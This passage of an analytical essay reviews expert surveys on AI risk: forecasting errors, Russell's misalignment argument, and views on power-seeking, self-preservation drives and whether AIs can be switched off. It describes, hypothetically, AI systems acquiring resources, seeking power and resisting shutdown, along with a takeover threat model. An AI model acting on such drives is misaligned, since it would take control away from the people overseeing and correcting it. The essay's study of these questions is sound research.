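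The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In 2023, ESPAI respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem within 27 years, or by about 2050. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how some 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI resolved one about three years later, in September 2026. That problem, Navier-Stokes, concerns the equations for how fluids flow.

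On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 150-year-old problem about prime numbers and another of the Millennium Prize problems. He found it with Anthropic's AI model Claude, according to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certifies that the proof is correct.

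The Riemann proof was a collaboration. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Alpöge says he guided the work to the right starting point and Claude far outpaced him near the end. The Navier-Stokes result is a cleaner test of the ESPAI forecast because the agents worked autonomously, although they relied on a strategy that two human mathematicians had developed.

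A 50% chance by 2050 includes the chance of earlier success, so a single early result wouldn't prove the forecast unreasonable. But other forecasters were surprised too. Mowshowitz reports that just before the announcement, the predicted date for the Riemann hypothesis on the forecasting site Metaculus was still about 2035, and in July it had been in the 2040s. He adds that many Metaculus users don't update their predictions often. LEAP's experts did better, though they only slightly favored the correct outcome. In 2025, their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

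### What do errors about speed mean for risk?

The forecast for mathematics was 24 years too late, but the forecast for HLMI need not be as far off. A computer can check a proof, whereas HLMI includes physical work and many tasks with no clear test of success. The safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should extend to anything people can definitely test, including improvements to AI. If he is right, the result makes a fast transition more likely. How much more likely depends on how much AI research relies on judgement that nobody can test quickly.

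For experts who think speed is dangerous, faster progress than expected is a reason to raise their estimates. Take someone who accepts LEAP's medians of 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress, and who for simplicity considers only those two possibilities. If they move from an even split to an 80% chance of rapid progress, their estimate for 2100 rises from 6% to

20% × 2% + 80% × 10% = 8.4%.

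That is a moderate increase, and it would be much smaller for people whose doubts were not mainly about whether powerful AI would arrive, such as the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration. They would need evidence about what such AI would do or how well people could stop it.

Short-run accuracy in the XPT had no clear link to views on long-run risk, so the superforecasters' poor forecasts of AI progress aren't enough reason to dismiss their low risk estimates. The lack of a clear link doesn't show that those estimates are right either, since most of the 38 questions weren't about AI and none was about whether a powerful system would turn against people.

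Some errors about the speed of AI progress are more directly relevant to a particular threat model. The AI Digest asked forecasters whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high during 2025. The median forecaster gave this a 30% chance, and it happened. Epoch AI attributes the error mainly to forecasters underestimating how much AI could help non-experts with biology. That error matters far more to someone who fears an engineered pandemic than whether HLMI arrives in 2047 or 2116.

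## Do experts agree on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe?

Fast progress is more dangerous if making AI safe takes a lot of work. In the 2023 ESPAI, most researchers thought a central part of that work was harder than other problems in AI, but fewer than a third thought it was more valuable to work on.

Respondents first read an argument by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, which AI Impacts reproduces on its results page. Russell worries that machines will become very good at making decisions, not that they will become conscious. He sees two problems. The system's objective may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down. Any sufficiently capable system will also prefer to keep itself running and acquire physical and computing resources, because these help it succeed at its task.

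The argument also explains why an objective that leaves something out can be so harmful. When an objective includes only some of the variables that affect an outcome, the system will often push the others to extreme values. For instance, an AI system might schedule delivery vans to maximise parcels delivered and minimise fuel used, with no mention of the drivers' rest. Every minute of rest that the system removes lets a van deliver slightly more, so the best schedule by its measure has no rest. Russell compares this to the story of King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

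About 1,300 respondents then answered three questions about the argument.

| How important is the problem? | How hard is it, compared with other problems in AI? | How valuable is it to work on today, compared with other problems in AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Among the most important in the field: 13% | Much harder: 21% | Much more valuable: 9% |
| Very important: 41% | Harder: 36% | More valuable: 22% |
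| Moderately important: 32% | As hard: 30% | As valuable: 39% |
| Not important: 9% | Easier: 10% | Less valuable: 22% |
| Not a real problem: 5% | Much easier: 3% | Much less valuable: 8% |

Although 54% of respondents called the problem at least very important and 57% called it harder than other problems, only 31% thought it more valuable to work on. If the same people answered the questions about importance and value, at least 23% of them considered the problem very important but no more valuable to work on than others.

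These answers are consistent, because the value of working on a problem depends on both how much a solution would be worth and how much progress the work would make. Suppose, using invented numbers, that solving Russell's problem is worth 100 units and a year of research raises the chance of solving it by one percentage point. If solving another problem is worth only 20 units but a year of research raises the chance by five points, a year spent on either problem is worth 1 unit.

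Respondents may also have thought that useful work had to wait for more advanced systems, or that other AI problems were just as important. But difficulty can be a reason to start early. If a problem takes thirty years to solve, a researcher who expects HLMI in 2047 has far less time to spare than one who expects it in 2116.

The 57% figure doesn't measure how many researchers expect safety work to fail. One respondent could think the problem is unusually hard but expect people to solve it in time, while another could think it is fairly easy but expect companies to release their systems without bothering to solve it. The second respondent may well give the higher probability of catastrophe, and much more research on the problem might do little to reassure them.

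Grace and colleagues report that respondents now rate the problem of making advanced AI safe as more important, more urgent and more difficult than respondents to the first ESPAI did in 2016. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% over the same period, so the headline estimate did not reflect this change in researchers' views about one of the main dangers. This may be because researchers also expect more people to work on the problem, or because their round-number answers hid the change.

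### Where does support for the argument drop?

A researcher can call Russell's argument important without accepting every step. ESPAI provides some evidence on the separate steps. About 650 respondents rated how likely each of eleven traits was to appear in at least some of the leading AI systems of 2043. Most thought it likely or very likely that some of these systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals (82%), talk like a human expert on most topics (81%) and frequently surprise people with their behaviour (69%).

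"Take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median answer below "even chance". Grace and colleagues find this notable because the trait is arguably the most sinister of the eleven and a prominent argument for extinction-level danger depends on it.

This looks like a serious break with Russell, who says that *any* sufficiently capable system will seek resources, because the question asked only about "at least some" systems. But someone who accepts his whole argument could still doubt that any system would be capable enough by the question's date of 2043, since the same survey's combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance only by 2047. The wording may also have mattered, since "attain power" sounds more like a coup than like an AI system reserving extra computers for itself.

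Field's 2025 survey gives some support to the timing explanation. He asked, without giving a date, whether drives for self-preservation and control would spontaneously emerge in "sufficiently advanced" AIs, and 51% agreed. This evidence is weak, though, because his respondents were a different and much smaller group.

Grace and colleagues also asked 912 ESPAI respondents how likely it was that users of typical state-of-the-art AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. This meant that the AI would correctly explain its internal decision-making in a way people could understand, whether or not the decision was a good one. 26% of respondents considered this very unlikely (below 10%), 35% unlikely (10 to 40%), 20% about even odds, 15% likely and 5% very likely.

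On the similar question about 2043, the median respondent gave an even chance that "at least some" AI systems could be trusted to explain their actions accurately. Respondents may have expected progress over those fifteen years, but they could also have given both answers without expecting much improvement, because the 2028 question was about typical systems, which is a harder standard to meet.

The table compares the steps of a typical argument for catastrophe from misaligned AI with the closest ESPAI questions.

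| Step | Closest result in the 2023 ESPAI |
|---|---|
| Machines become capable enough to be dangerous | 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 |
| They pursue goals in ways people didn't foresee | 82% thought this at least likely for some systems by 2043 |
| People can't tell why the systems act as they do | 61% thought it unlikely that users would know the true reasons in 2028 |
| The mismatch between goals and values is hard to fix | 57% called this harder than other AI problems |
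| The systems try to gain power | Median below even chance for some systems by 2043 |
| People can't control them, and humanity dies out or permanently loses power | Median of 10% |

Most respondents accepted something close to the second, third and fourth steps. Support was lower for power-seeking and lower still for the catastrophe itself. These figures can't simply be multiplied together, because they come from different groups of respondents and refer to different dates. The 82% figure is also too high as a measure of support for the second step, because an unexpected way to achieve a goal may be a welcome one, such as a clever proof.

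The drop at power-seeking matters because some threat models don't need that step. AI systems that pursue easy-to-measure goals could do lasting damage without seeking control, and gradual disempowerment could happen even if every system did what its owner asked. But a takeover by a single misaligned system is hard to imagine without power-seeking. So two researchers could both call Russell's argument very important and still expect different outcomes. One who accepts only the part about badly specified objectives might expect something like the delivery schedule on a much larger scale, while one who also accepts the part about resources might expect a machine that resists being switched off.

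### AI as a tool or as an agent

Field designed his survey to find out why experts disagree so much about existential risk. He emailed it to 1,090 people, and about 10% responded. Most of those he contacted had published at NeurIPS, about 100 were PhD students, and about 20 were his LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship programme where he did the project. Of the 111 respondents, 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

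Field used a language model to extract common objections from 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers, then turned the main ones into nine statements. Respondents rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Five of the statements form the two clusters he found.

| Statement | Share agreeing | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
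| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

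People who agreed with one of the first three statements tended to agree with the other two. Field calls this the view of AI as a "controllable tool". The last two statements belong to the view of AI as an "uncontrollable agent". People who hold this view think of future systems as more like a new species than like software.

The clusters are evidence that certain beliefs tend to go together, but they are fairly weak evidence for the two distinct worldviews Field describes. He drew a link between two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at 0.25 one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many respondents must therefore hold a mixture of the two views.

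Safety researchers and academics seem to disagree less about what drives advanced AI will develop than about whether people could stop it. Of the five statements, they were closest on whether self-preservation drives will emerge, with means of 3.71 and 3.35 respectively. They were much further apart on whether people can always turn off a badly behaved system and on whether the risks are overstated. The sceptics and concerned forecasters in the adversarial collaboration also agreed that powerful AI was likely but disagreed about what would happen next.

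However, the averages for safety researchers probably come from only seven people, since every average is a multiple of one seventh. The gap on the off switch is still large enough to be believable. If there were seven respondents, a mean of 1.29 is possible only if none of them agreed with the statement.

### Do sceptics just not know the arguments?

Field also asked how well respondents knew four concepts from AI safety. Many AI experts knew little about them.

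| Concept | Meaning | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems that become more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal | 63% | 21% |
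| Coherent extrapolated volition | A proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

(Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Among those who knew instrumental convergence, 29% thought that future AIs will be tools without their own goals, compared with 41% of those who didn't.

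The first gap depends on very few people. The published statistics suggest that only about 80 respondents rated the statements, so perhaps 20 of them knew scalable oversight well, and 15% of 20 is three people. If all seven safety researchers were among those 20, removing them leaves three out of 13, or 23%. That is still lower than 41%, but in such a small group the difference could easily be chance. The safety researchers chose to work on safety, and Field recruited most of them through a safety fellowship, so their knowledge and their concern probably have a common source.

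The link also depends on which belief is used to measure concern. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.30 with trust in the off switch and at −0.23 with the opinion that catastrophic risks are overstated, but at only 0.09 with the opinion that researchers should be concerned about such risks. The correlation with that last opinion was 0.06 for scalable oversight and −0.06 for the alignment problem, the other two concepts Field compared. People who had never heard of the concepts were about as likely as anyone else to say that researchers should be concerned.

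Respondents can also accept an idea without knowing its name. Most of Field's respondents barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", an idea close to Russell's claim that capable systems will try to survive and acquire resources. Yet about half agreed that self-preservation drives would emerge.

Even a strong correlation could arise because reading about AI safety makes people worried or because worried people read about it. Field ran a small experiment that can help distinguish these explanations. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings and asked for their opinions before and after. The readings were Russell's *Myths and Moonshine*, Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future, and a WIRED article about AI that didn't mention existential risk.

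If unfamiliarity were the main cause of low concern, respondents should have become more worried after reading the arguments. They became slightly more worried, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Readers found Russell's piece the most convincing, though it didn't clearly change their minds either. Field thinks people may be defensive or may find it hard to revise a coherent worldview. Both explanations count against his suggestion that sceptics mainly need to learn the arguments.

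The experiment was too small to be conclusive. Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, or about 22 per reading. The readings also took less than five minutes, and such a short excerpt may have little effect on someone who would change their mind after a month of study.

ESPAI provides a larger test, because Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. One comparison in the paper's appendix seems to show a very strong link. In it, 71% of those who had thought a lot about the subject put more than a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about it.

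But the 71% figure is probably a mistake. If 71% of the group had given more than 10%, the group's median would be above 10%, but the same appendix lists a median of 5%. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the whole sample, in which only 38% gave at least 10%.

The other comparisons show a much weaker link. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% both for people who had thought more and for people who had thought less. On the questions about extinction, the medians were 9% and 5% respectively. People who had thought more also gave a higher median probability to an extremely good outcome, 15% compared with 10%, so they weren't simply more pessimistic.

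The people who had thought least about the subject had the same median estimate for extinction as the whole sample. If most low estimates came from a lack of thought, or if concern were a strong reason for thinking about the subject, this group should have been much less worried than everyone else. Both effects may exist, but neither seems to explain most of the disagreement.

People who have thought a lot about AI may not have studied AI safety. In the AI Impacts FAQ, the example for "a lot" of thought is having thought enough to have one's own views on the topic, which someone could do without ever reading a paper on alignment. A better test would give a few hundred randomly chosen researchers several hours of reading from both sides and ask them again months later.

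Some sceptics also have objections that more reading might not remove. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent objected that current methods don't lead to general AI at all. Another said the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", not evil AI. A third said the danger comes from slow harms that build up, such as fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons, rather than from rogue AI. The last two may be as worried about AI as many safety researchers, but about different dangers. If they rated Russell's problem as unimportant, that wouldn't mean they think AI is safe.

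### More safety research, but at what speed?

AI researchers agree more on whether safety research should get higher priority than on most questions about the danger. Grace and colleagues asked 1,329 of them how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with now. Of those, 34% said "much more", 36% said "more", 22% wanted about the same and 8% wanted less. The total who wanted more, 70%, was up from 49% in 2016 and 68% in 2022, so most of the rise came before ChatGPT was released.

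Only 17% of Field's respondents agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. Respondents in industry disagreed slightly more strongly than safety researchers did.

But experts disagree about how fast AI should advance. Grace and colleagues asked 675 respondents which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future.

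| Preferred rate | Share |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

About 35% of respondents preferred slower progress and 38% preferred faster. They had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so their answers shouldn't reflect worry that a careful company or country would fall behind its rivals. Those who chose faster progress may have expected large benefits from AI, or doubted that a slower pace would make it safer.

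Different random groups answered the questions about research and speed, but both groups should represent the whole sample. Since 70% wanted more safety research and 35% wanted slower progress, at least half of those who wanted more research did not want slower progress. Similarly, about half of Field's respondents wanted people to build AGI soon or as fast as possible, although 77% said researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

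The question behind the 70% was too broad to show whether researchers fear the same thing. It defined AI safety research as any research aimed mainly at minimising the potential risks of AI. The examples included making algorithms easier to interpret, studying long-term existential risks, and policy research on how to maximise AI's public benefits. Half the respondents also saw an example about measuring and reducing bias in AI models, but this made no detectable difference to their answers.

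Suppose one researcher fears a takeover by misaligned AI, another fears engineered viruses, and a third fears unfair hiring software. All three could answer on a survey that they want "much more" safety research and still compete for the same funding, because they want different research. The first might want better ways to supervise powerful systems, the second tests of whether models can help terrorists, and the third audits for discrimination.

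This may also be why 70% wanted more safety research even though only 31% considered Russell's problem more valuable to work on than other AI problems. Some of the 70% probably had other kinds of safety research in mind. Others may have wanted more work on Russell's problem because they thought it was as valuable as the rest but received far less attention.

Disagreement about speed is equally poor evidence that researchers have different threat models. Two people could both expect misaligned AI to be the main danger but disagree about how fast to go. One might want slower progress to leave more time for safety research, while the other might see less reason to wait because they think researchers can learn little about dangerous systems until they have more advanced ones to study. To show whether the people who want more safety research share a threat model, a future survey would need a question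 about which danger they want the research to reduce.
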